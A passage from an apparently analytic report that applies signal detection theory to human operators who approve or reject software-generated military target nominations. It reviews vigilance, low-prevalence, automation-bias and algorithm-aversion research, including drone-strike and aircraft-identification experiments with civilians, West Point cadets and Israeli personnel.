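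The same error could arise with operators who almost never reject a valid nomination. Suppose an operator has a true d′ of 4.5 throughout a trial and sees 900 valid and 100 invalid nominations in each half. Between the halves, c moves from −1.25 to −1.75. The operator approves about 16 invalid nominations in the first half and 31 in the second. The expected number of wrong rejections is 0.2 in the first half and lower in the second, so the log will probably contain none from either half.

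If the analyst uses the standard correction of replacing each zero count with 0.5, the measured d′ falls from about 4.3 to 3.8, although the operator's ability to discriminate has not changed. The measured criterion moves by 0.25, half the true shift.

Thomson and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people looked for the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. The remaining words all named everyday objects for one group, but for a second group a few named creatures without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. Sensitivity appeared to decline in both groups when the calculation included every word. When it included only the four-legged animals and the creatures without four legs, the criterion still shifted but sensitivity did not decline.

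Fraulini and colleagues (2017) raised theoretical and methodological objections to this critique, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that it ignored large parts of the literature. The critique does not easily explain Parasuraman's 1979 result. False alarms in that experiment were common enough that a drop was visible in every group, yet sensitivity declined in only one.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In simulations, McCarley, Yamani and Gyles (2021) found that A′, a popular alternative to d′, falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity is constant. A measure that corrects for extreme rates was much less distorted, although no correction can recover an error rate too low to produce any errors.

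Lapses can look like a loss of sensitivity too. Researchers can tell the two apart by varying how obvious the signals are, because an inattentive observer misses even obvious ones. Gyles and co-workers did this in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (2021), where 129 people judged whether the gap between two markers exceeded a set size. Comparing the first and last four minutes, the researchers found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a conservative shift and only weak evidence of lower sensitivity.

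Their later experiment used a task more like weighing evidence about a target. For 12 minutes, 180 people saw 40 sets of four numbers a minute and judged whether each set came from normal or malicious network activity. Lapses rose from about 5% to 7% of trials, but on the other trials people became slightly better at telling the two apart, and their criterion stayed the same. The share of sets they reported as malicious barely changed. If every lapse by a target operator ended in an approval, the same increase in lapses would raise F from about 0.34 to 0.35 for an operator who approves 30% of the invalid nominations they inspect.

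In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) accept that the two causes cannot be told apart when false-alarm rates are near zero. They recommend a task, adapted to produce more false alarms, in which people watch for images that stay on the screen slightly longer than the rest. Their laboratory has since used versions of this task and reported evidence for each cause.

In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (2025), Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues had 56 people watch images that lasted either 0.8 or 1.2 seconds and respond only to the longer ones. Sensitivity fell over time and the criterion became more conservative. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (2026), Skinner, Cook and colleagues had people classify every image as short or long. The criterion shifted again, but sensitivity did not change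 significantly. People also left more images unclassified as time went on, but this did not cause the shift.

The 2026 version is closer to target approval because it required a decision on every item. But its images stayed on screen longer, so they came at about 36 a minute instead of about 70. The slower rate may be what preserved sensitivity.

*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports a large loss of sensitivity during an 18-minute task with 50 items a minute. Participants without feedback lost sensitivity by an average of 1.09 standard deviations of the individual changes, while those who received periodic feedback lost only 0.40 and shifted their criterion less. Overall, the criterion shift is the more dependable finding, but it is too early to dismiss every loss of sensitivity at high event rates as an artefact.

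### From flashes and tones to nominations

Laboratory studies usually set the boundary for a high event rate at 24 events a minute, which leaves 2.5 seconds for each. An operator who has 20 seconds for each nomination handles 3 a minute, and the busiest operator in the earlier worked case, at 360 an hour, handles 6 a minute. Taken literally, the boundary would class almost all target approval as low event rate work.

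But people can judge a flash or a tone in a fraction of a second, while judging a nomination may take all the time the operator has. Someone who needs half a second for each of 24 flashes a minute is busy for 12 seconds of that minute, and an operator who needs 15 seconds for each of 3 nominations a minute is busy for 45. If fatigue depends on how much of the time people spend deciding, the operator has the more demanding job despite the lower event rate.

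Airport screening suggests that a rate far below 24 a minute can be demanding. In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed sessions of up to 30 minutes at an international airport, where software inserted images of fictional threats into X-rays of real luggage. The share of threats that screeners detected fell by 2 percentage points during a session, but only when they inspected more than 5.4 images a minute. That rate allows about 11 seconds per image, close to the 10 seconds available to the busiest operator in the worked case. Meuter and Lacherez chose 5.4 because it split the sessions into equal halves, so it isn't a point at which performance breaks down. They had no false-alarm rates, so they could not tell lost sensitivity from a shift in criterion.

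Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports a laboratory experiment that could separate changes in sensitivity from changes in criterion. Seventy-one professional screeners inspected X-ray images for an hour, either continuously or with a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes. Sensitivity did not decline in either group. When one bag in eight contained a threat, screeners became more willing to pass bags during the first 20 to 40 minutes, and their criterion then stayed stable. When half of the bags contained a threat, they became less willing to pass them, so the direction of the shift depends on how rare threats are. Breaks made no difference to performance, although screeners without them reported more distress.

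Buser and colleagues then had screeners at a European airport work for up to an hour at a time over four months. The share of inserted threats they detected fell during a session only when they were inspecting many images per minute. Screeners also became faster and rejected fewer bags as the session went on, which suggests a shift in criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity.

The largest test comes from English breast screening, where experts must decide on every case and can take as long as they need. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the decisions of 360 experts on mammograms from more than a million women, about 1% of whom had cancer. The median decision took 36 seconds. Over 200 consecutive cases, the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The share of women recalled for further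 tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, but the share of cancers detected did not change.

Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain the drop in recalls, because in half of the trial two experts read the same batch in opposite orders and both recalled fewer women as they went on. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter threshold for recall, with no matching change in d′. The experts may have recalled so many women with minimal signs at first that a stricter threshold led them to miss few additional cancers. The result was less favourable in a similar programme in Norway, where false positives fell by 19% over the first 100 cases but detected cancers also fell by 5%.

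In target approval, the equivalent change would be that operators approve more readily and wrongly reject fewer valid targets. They might also approve more invalid ones, depending on their starting point. The fall in recalls in England corresponds to a criterion shift of just under 0.2. The operator in the earlier example already approves 30% of invalid nominations, so a shift of 0.2 would raise F from 0.30 to 0.37, and that operator lacks the margin the English experts had for becoming less suspicious.

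In these field studies, the criterion shift appears at a few items a minute and when people must respond to each one, which makes it the most transferable result of vigilance research. The evidence that a long work period reduces sensitivity at such rates is much weaker. The airport findings suggest that it may do so under heavy loads, but nobody has shown that the combination of memory load and fast events, which mattered in studies with tones, also matters for inspections lasting 10 or 20 seconds.

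Findings about lapses of attention in vigilance tasks apply only partly to target approval. In a classic vigilance task, an observer who doesn't respond to a signal has missed it. When approval requires pressing a button, an operator whose mind wanders leaves the nomination waiting, unless the system treats no response as approval or the operator presses the button out of habit.

Mammogram readers also choose their own pace and breaks, which an operator with a filling queue may be unable to do. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this control may be why the readers' detection did not decline. The National Academies cite experiments by Scerbo and colleagues in which people performed worse when events came at irregular intervals, because they could no longer rest between events. Operators would lose the same rest if nominations arrived in unpredictable bursts, even if the average request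 rate seemed manageable.

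## Rare errors and the shift toward approving

People tend to overlook rare things, even at the start of a watch. When an operator's software is usually right, invalid nominations are rare, and an operator who overlooks one approves it.

### Searching for rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Two years later Wolfe's group had volunteers look for guns and knives in luggage. The volunteers missed about 20% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one and over 40% when 2% did, as Cain reports in *Vigilance decrement*, a set of lecture slides. The weapons were equally hard to see in both conditions. False alarms became less common as weapons became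 rarer, which suggests that people wanted more evidence before reporting a weapon.

Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. As in the vigilance studies, the rare target corresponds to an invalid nomination, so a searcher who becomes more reluctant to report weapons is like an operator who becomes more reluctant to reject nominations, which means a lower c.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between searches with rare targets (1–30% of displays) and common ones (40–60%). When targets were rare, the criterion moved towards "no target" by an average of 1.80 standard deviations. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The criterion shift did not differ reliably between novices and professionals. The average shift is probably too high, since smaller studies reported larger shifts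 and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Still, almost any new study of this kind would be expected to find a shift in the same direction.

The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. But Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, found it when people watched constantly changing displays, which are closer to drone video than still images are.

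The rarity of each kind of error may matter, as well as the overall error rate. Players of a luggage-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice with the rarest items. An operator might similarly become good at catching stale coordinates, which turn up every day, but still approve an ambulance mislabeled as a target, an error the software makes once a year.

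### The same miss rates applied to approvals

Suppose operators wrongly approved invalid nominations as often as Wolfe's volunteers missed weapons in 2007. If half of 1,000 nominations were invalid, they would approve about 100 of the 500 invalid ones. If 2% were invalid, they would approve about 8 of the 20. Anyone counting mistaken approvals would see a large improvement, although each invalid nomination would be twice as likely to be approved.

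The table compares these rates with the best policy for an operator with a d′ of 2, at three values of K, which measures how bad a false approval is relative to a wrong rejection. The experimental F for 10% is interpolated on the assumption that the criterion moves in proportion to the log odds of validity.

| Invalid nominations | F from the experiment | False approvals per 1,000 | Best F, K = 3 | Best F, K = 10 | Best F, K = 50 |
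|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.02 | <0.01 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 2% | 0.40 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

The best F rises in every column, because overruling software that is rarely wrong requires stronger evidence. The volunteers' criterion moved less than is best in theory. With a constant d′, an increase in misses from 20% to 40% corresponds to a shift of about 0.6 in c. The best shift between the same two prevalences is about 1.9 if d′ is 2. K doesn't change the best shift, because it moves the best criterion by the same amount at both prevalences.

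A higher F when errors are rare is therefore not a mistake in itself. Whether the operator ends up too ready to approve or too strict depends on K and the share of nominations that are invalid. If K is 50, an operator with the experimental rates is too ready to approve in all three rows. If K is 3, the same operator is too ready to approve when half of the nominations are invalid, and too strict when 2% are.

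### Machines with constant reliability

Factors other than rarity also make people miss machine errors. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults perform three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and participants had to catch any that the automation missed.

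The automation always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some participants and 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. The groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, participants with variable automation caught significantly more of the malfunctions it missed. Their detection rate soon passed 80%, while the rate for participants with constant automation remained low.

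Among participants with constant automation, it made no significant difference whether the automation missed two malfunctions per block or seven. Rarity therefore can't explain the result. Parasuraman and colleagues think people form an early opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way, then stop questioning that opinion. When the automation failed completely near the end, these participants improved but did not catch up with the other group.

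*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. Participants caught far fewer automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied, and the difference emerged after about 20 minutes. But when monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently in both conditions. If this carries over to targeting, an operator who also answers the radio and steers a sensor is at greater risk of missing errors than one who only reviews nominations.

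Having only one task may not offer much protection against automation bias. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and found the bias in single tasks too, mostly where people had to make a diagnosis and the machine's answer was hard to verify. Approving a target from a grainy image is probably more like these tasks than like watching four gauges. But few of the studies tested statistically whether people made more such errors with the machine than without it.

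Lyell and Coiera also reported that automation bias caused more errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, conclude from this that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. But the aids differed in both accuracy and consistency, and the 1992 experiment suggests that consistency is the cause.

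The flight simulation differs importantly from target approval. Its automation failed by not reporting a malfunction, so the experiments measured reliance, whereas an operator who approves an invalid nomination is complying with a positive recommendation.

A study of radiologists is a closer comparison, because the machine gave an answer for every case. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. All the readers started with the same ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much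 that initial run reduced their accuracy.

### How unfound errors build trust

An operator's trust in the software can begin with luck. If 10% of nominations are invalid, about one operator in eight will find that the first 20 are all valid. If operators approve 30% of the invalid ones without noticing anything wrong, about one in four will see no errors in the first 20.

The operator may then start to check less. Searchers look at fewer objects in each display when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. In *Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search*, Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues (2024) had 695 people look for weapons in simulated luggage scans, 20% of which contained one. As the session went on, people answered faster and became more likely to say there was no weapon.

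Whether this happens with approvals may depend on how the operator checks. Wolfe and Van Wert ran a luggage search in which 98% of bags contained a target. False alarms increased, but people did not answer "target present" any faster, according to the abstract that Schneier reproduces in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. An operator who looks for a launcher and approves on finding one resembles these searchers, and might keep checking for just as long. An operator who looks for a reason to reject, and approves on finding none, is in effect answering "target absent", which people do answer faster when it is the common answer.

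Shorter checks catch fewer errors, which can set off a vicious circle like the one Gawron describes, because each error that goes unnoticed looks like another correct nomination. Suppose that rejected nominations go back for more observation, so the operator hears about every wrong rejection, but nobody ever tells the operator about a false approval. The operator's estimate of the invalid share will then be

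(1 − π) × (1 − F)

which is below the true share, 1 − π, whenever F is above zero.

For an operator with a d′ of 2 and a K of 3, the best F is 0.33 when 10% of nominations are invalid, so the operator finds only 6.7 errors per 100 nominations. If they then adopt the best criterion for an error rate of 6.7%, F rises to 0.41 and they find 5.9. As they keep revising the estimate, F settles at 0.45 and the apparent error rate at 5.5%.

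If shorter checks have lowered d′ to 1.5, the process doesn't settle. The best F starts at 0.49 and rises above 0.9 after four revisions, and the operator ends up approving almost everything. Real operators probably adjust their criterion less at each step, but the calculation shows that a moderate loss of sensitivity can turn a limited drift into approval by default.

The direction of the drift depends on which mistakes operators hear about. Operators who hear about none might assume that all their rejections were correct. At a d′ of 2, they would reject 6.7 invalid nominations and 5.5 valid ones out of 100, conclude that 12% were invalid, and become slightly stricter. If their unit reviewed only rejections, they would learn which ones were wrong but not which invalid nominations they had approved. They would then underestimate how many nominations were invalid, which could push them towards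 approving even if the reviews were accurate.

### Justified and excessive shifts

A shift towards approving is justified, in the sense of minimising expected loss, as far as the best criterion for the true π and the chosen K. Anything beyond that is excessive. (If a commander has capped F instead of choosing a K, no rise in F above the cap is justified, however reliable the software becomes.)

Suppose that in the example with a d′ of 2, a K of 3 and 10% invalid nominations, an analyst measures the operator's c as −1.10. The best criterion would be +0.55 if half of the nominations were invalid, and is −0.55 when 10% are, so a shift of 1.10 toward approving is justified. If the operator believes that only 5.5% are invalid, the best criterion for that belief is −0.87, so the mistaken belief explains another 0.32. The remaining 0.23 must come from something else, such as giving too little weight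 to the stakes or approving some nominations by default.

| Criterion | c | F |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the true share of invalid nominations (10%) | −0.55 | 0.33 |
| Best for the share the operator believes (5.5%) | −0.87 | 0.45 |
| Measured | −1.10 | 0.54 |

This calculation requires the true status of a sample of both approved and rejected nominations, which gives π, H and F. Seeded nominations, which are test items of known validity, could also supply H and F. The analyst also needs the commander's value of K and the operator's estimate of how often the software is wrong. Inspection times would help the analyst tell whether the unexplained part comes from skipped checks.

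It is best to ask operators how common they think errors are instead of assuming that they believe the figure in a briefing. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* reports that expectations people form from experience affect their searches differently from expectations based on instructions.

Another approach is to observe operators when the software gets worse. An operator who set a low criterion because most nominations were valid should become stricter as errors become more common. If c stays the same after π falls, a shift toward approving that was justified has become excessive. A slow response could still be reasonable at first, since it takes time to tell a real decline from a few chance errors.

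### When feedback weakens or reverses the shift

In many experiments on rare targets, people learn after every answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback made the criterion shift larger by about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, the feedback is most often that "no target" was correct, so people learn to expect the same next time. Operators seldom get such feedback on their approvals, so laboratory results may overstate how far their criterion will shift.

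In some tasks, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when participants received feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments that found this for matching unfamiliar faces and spotting road hazards. Lyu and colleagues found the same when novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells.

People can also shift the other way. When Levari and colleagues made one category of item rarer and gave no feedback, people began to put more borderline items into that category. One explanation is that giving the same answer repeatedly makes people doubt their idea of what they are looking for. An operator who has found nothing wrong for hours might similarly begin to reject nominations that would have seemed acceptable earlier.

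Misleading feedback can also produce a reversal. Kunar and colleagues had people search mammograms for rare cancers and gave them summaries that exaggerated how many they had missed. The searchers became too willing to report cancer. Accurate feedback also works if targets are temporarily common. Of the several remedies Wolfe's group tried in 2007, only short bursts of frequent weapons with feedback increased the detection of rare weapons. The bursts also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which would be expected if they moved the criterion without improving sensitivity. In targeting, the same effect would mean more wrong rejections.

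### Losing compliance after false alarms

Software that is often wrong can make operators too reluctant to approve. In studies of automation, false alarms are a common reason people stop using a system, and even a good detector produces many of them when the thing it detects is rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, letting through 10% of the invalid ones made about two in three nominations invalid.

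Much of the resulting loss of compliance would be justified. For an operator with a d′ of 2 and a K of 3, the best criterion at that error rate is +0.93, which means rejecting 47% of valid nominations. Results from the earlier experiments conflict on how strongly people react. Alarm accuracy mattered in the studies Schuler pooled, but made no reliable difference in Zuniga and colleagues' experiment.

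Some people give a machine too little weight even when it performs well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists underweighted an AI's predictions, and that seeing them did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. In Dratsch's experiment, by contrast, radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. These findings are compatible, because someone who underweights good advice may still follow bad advice when they can't see what is wrong with it.

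Lost compliance becomes excessive if it continues after the software improves. Suppose engineers tighten the software's threshold until 94% of nominations are valid. An operator who kept the criterion at +0.93 would reject about 44 valid nominations in every 100 received, compared with about 3 at the new best criterion. If nobody checks the rejected nominations, the operator could go on believing that the software is as bad as it was.

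## Experiments on machine advice in identifying targets

In a few experiments, people have identified a simulated target, seen a machine's opinion, and then had the chance to change their answer. In an early one, reported in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, Klichowski (2020) asked 1,500 people to imagine a police officer with one minute to find the terrorist among six people. They knew only how many Facebook friends each person had and how often each one posted, which gave them no sound basis for any answer. Almost nobody picked the suspects with entirely average figures, but when an AI named one of these, 35% chose that suspect. Among 55 people who watched a humanoid robot make the same choice, more than 85% agreed with it.

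These participants had no way to check the advice, and some thought the AI must have information they didn't. Later experiments gave people some evidence of their own, so they could reject bad advice and accept good advice.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, presented their task as a drone mission. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot then gave its opinion, participants answered again, and finally they chose whether to fire a missile.

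The robot agreed with the participant's first answer in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether that answer was right. Participants did not know this, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 US adults, online |
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
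| Identification reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decision to fire or withdraw went against the first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98% of the time, so the loss of accuracy came from the trials where it disagreed. Over all 12 trials, accuracy in the first experiment would have fallen from 72% to about 63%.

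The robot's manner had little effect on the result. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. People reversed 65.1% of their identifications when a plain machine gave its opinion in a text box, compared with 67.9% for the talking humanoid.

In both experiments, people were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, and less willing to switch from holding fire to attacking than the reverse. One would expect this of people who think wrongly approving an attack is worse than wrongly rejecting one. Before the task they had seen pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, although the instructions also said that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths. The software in a targeting queue only recommends attacks, so the pooled reversal rates probably overstate how often people would change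 their minds to agree with it.

Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust, and it was when measured against the truth, but it is less clear that the participants were unreasonable. If someone believes that a machine is right more often than they are, and the two judge independently, their best policy is to defer to the machine whenever they disagree. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. The robot had told them that it was fallible, but also that it was programmed to process such images, and it had agreed with them in the practice trial.

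Twelve trials without feedback are too few for a person to recognize a useless adviser from disagreements alone. In about one of every 11 sessions, someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with even a perfect machine on six or more of the 12 trials.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

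People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Unlike the 58.3% in the robot experiment, this figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Random advice on a question with two answers contradicts people about half of the time. If nearly all the changes followed a contradiction, people changed their answer in about 46% of the rounds in which the advice contradicted them, so most of the apparent gap between the two experiments comes from counting the rounds with agreement.

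The task was also hard for the public. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, hardly better than guessing. Those who did worst in practice changed their answers most often after advice from an AI. People who had got none right changed more than 25% of their answers, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what people knew about AI. With other factors held constant, the predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. They attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little. But half of the advice was correct, so switching could improve an answer.

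### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They counted errors only when the advice was attributed to an AI, and only in the five easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide.

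| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed incorrect advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9% and 9.0% figures are shares of all these trials, including those where the advice was correct, so they understate how often people followed incorrect advice when they received it. If half of the advice was incorrect, as the random assignment implies, cadets received about 258 pieces of incorrect advice and followed 7.8% of them, while civilians received about 796 and followed 18%.

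A regression in the same paper estimates the same behaviour with a different denominator and gives nearly the same figures, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. It covers only the 870 trials with incorrect advice and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it.

Applying the same correction to the last row of the table implies that both groups rejected about 90% of the correct advice, even though the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice. The figure is probably this high because the paper counts any failure to switch as a rejection. Someone who says "enemy", hears the AI say "enemy" and keeps the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

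Kahn and colleagues call the rejection of correct advice "algorithm aversion" and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias among both cadets and civilians. They concede that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. If the measure also includes people who already agreed with the machine, the counts don't support their conclusion, and the similar rates of 44% and 45% don't show that the two groups were equally averse to good advice.

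The finding about incorrect advice is more secure. Such advice contradicts only people whose first answer was right, and the cadets were probably right more often, so they had more chances to be misled but were misled less often. If first answers were as accurate as those in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians), cadets followed about 10% of the incorrect advice that contradicted them, and civilians about 35%. The civilian figure is probably too high, because the same assumption implies that civilians accepted incorrect advice more often than correct advice.

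Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how the adviser was described. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told it was "still undergoing testing", while the civilians' rates hardly differed. The cadets were sensibly adjusting their criterion to the reliability they had been told about, but this could not help them tell good advice from bad, because in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

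West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about decisions in combat. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this made the cadets harder to mislead, but say they cannot prove it. There are other possible reasons. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, 72% of those who did were men, compared with 43% of the civilians, and the civilians had answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

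### Telling good advice from bad

Detection theory can also describe how people respond to advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, count accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. Sensitivity is how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and a negative criterion means they accept advice readily. For an operator who sees only nominations, the hit and false alarm rates are the same H and F as before.

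When a question has only two answers, advice that contradicts someone's first answer is correct exactly when that answer was wrong, so telling good contrary advice from bad means knowing when one has made a mistake. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had some sense of when they were wrong. Those who kept their first answer had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, while those who changed it had rated theirs at 49. Participants also changed their answer more often when it had been wrong.

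The published figures for the first robot experiment allow a rough estimate of both rates. Let a be the share of correct contrary advice that people accepted and b the share of incorrect contrary advice. If first answers were right 72.1% of the time in the trials with disagreement, as they were overall, the reversal rate and the final accuracy give two equations:

0.279a + 0.721b = 0.583

0.279a + 0.721(1 − b) = 0.538

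The solution is a = 0.72 and b = 0.53, so d′ is about 0.5 and c is about −0.3. For the second experiment, the same calculation would mean that people accepted bad advice more readily than good, which contradicts that experiment's regression results. The assumption about first answers must therefore be wrong there, and the estimate for the first experiment is only approximate.

By contrast, Berger and colleagues pooled ten data sets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted people, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong.

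| | Robot experiment | Berger and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct contrary advice accepted | 72% | 34% |
| Incorrect contrary advice accepted | 53% | 20% |
| d′ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| c | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Best c for accuracy | +1.9 | −1.1 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 54% | 52% |
| Accuracy if people never gave way | 72% | 38% |
| Accuracy if people always gave way | 28% | 62% |

People were about equally bad at telling good advice from bad in the two cases, but differed in how readily they accepted it. People usually accepted the robot's contrary opinions, though most were wrong, and usually refused the AI's contrary opinions in the other tasks, though most were right. Tossing a coin to decide each disagreement would have done almost as well in both cases.

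A psychologist would warn of automation bias after looking only at the first column, or of algorithm aversion after looking only at the second. Correcting automation bias calls for more suspicion of the machine's advice and correcting algorithm aversion calls for less, but better discrimination would help with both.

The cadets can't be placed in this table. They rarely accepted incorrect advice, but this could reflect a high d′, a high c or both. To separate the two, we would need to know how often cadets accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer, and this is unclear from the published counts.

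### Why the results differ

The difference may depend on whether people could check their answers. In the robot experiment the symbol was gone, so people could consult only their memory, while in the easier aircraft rounds they could compare the picture with a guide. But in the harder rounds of the nine-country survey, where one feature was completely hidden, people switched only about three percentage points more often than in the easier ones. The guide may have made little difference because many people could not, or did not, use it well, even when it would have settled the question.

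Skill probably matters more. Someone who can identify an aircraft confidently has a reason to overrule a machine, and the cadets did much better in practice than the civilians. By contrast, participants in the robot experiment were right 72% of the time but not very sure of themselves. Holbrook and colleagues had deliberately made the task hard enough to leave people uncertain.

The quality of the advice also affects the results. In the robot and aircraft experiments, the advice was right about half of the time. For anyone who does better than chance on their own, most advice that contradicts their judgment is then wrong. Deferring more often can only hurt such a person unless they are good at picking out the correct advice, so an experiment with random advice is much better suited to revealing harm from deference than benefit.

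If the participants in the first robot experiment had accepted contrary advice at the same rates (72% when it was correct and 53% when it was incorrect) from a machine that was right 95% of the time and made its errors independently of theirs, their accuracy would have risen from 72% to 89%. They would still have been less accurate than the machine, because they would have rejected some of its correct advice. They would therefore have deferred somewhat too little to this machine, although the same readiness to defer looks alarming when the advice is random.

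A reversal rate therefore means little until one knows how often the advice was right. Deferring to targeting software may still be unsafe, because the software may make the same mistakes as the operator.

The experiments also differ from most approval systems in the order of events. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, so deferring to it meant admitting a mistake. An operator who receives a nomination already labelled as a target has no earlier answer to defend, and may never form an independent one. The experiments could therefore understate how much operators defer when working through a queue, even if the random advice makes deference look more harmful than it would be with good software.

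### Strike decisions by military personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real targeting. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, it tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of a system that a military has used to select targets. The abstract reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. One of the researchers wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from the software. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no automation bias.

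In the Israeli study, "aversion" means approving less often on a machine's recommendation than on a person's. The West Point researchers used it to mean failing to adopt correct advice. A group can show one kind of aversion without the other. A group that approved 90% of strikes recommended by an officer and 80% of those recommended by software would be averse to the software in the Israeli sense, but might still be approving far too many invalid targets from both. The lower approval rate for software would not be a bias if officers' recommendations were more reliable. In detection terms, the reported difference suggests a higher criterion for machine advice but gives no information about d′.

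Even so, it is important evidence against assuming that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. The Australian Army Research Centre came to a similar view after simulations in which participants had to decide whether to use lethal force, and warned that people may disregard a decision-support system's data entirely.

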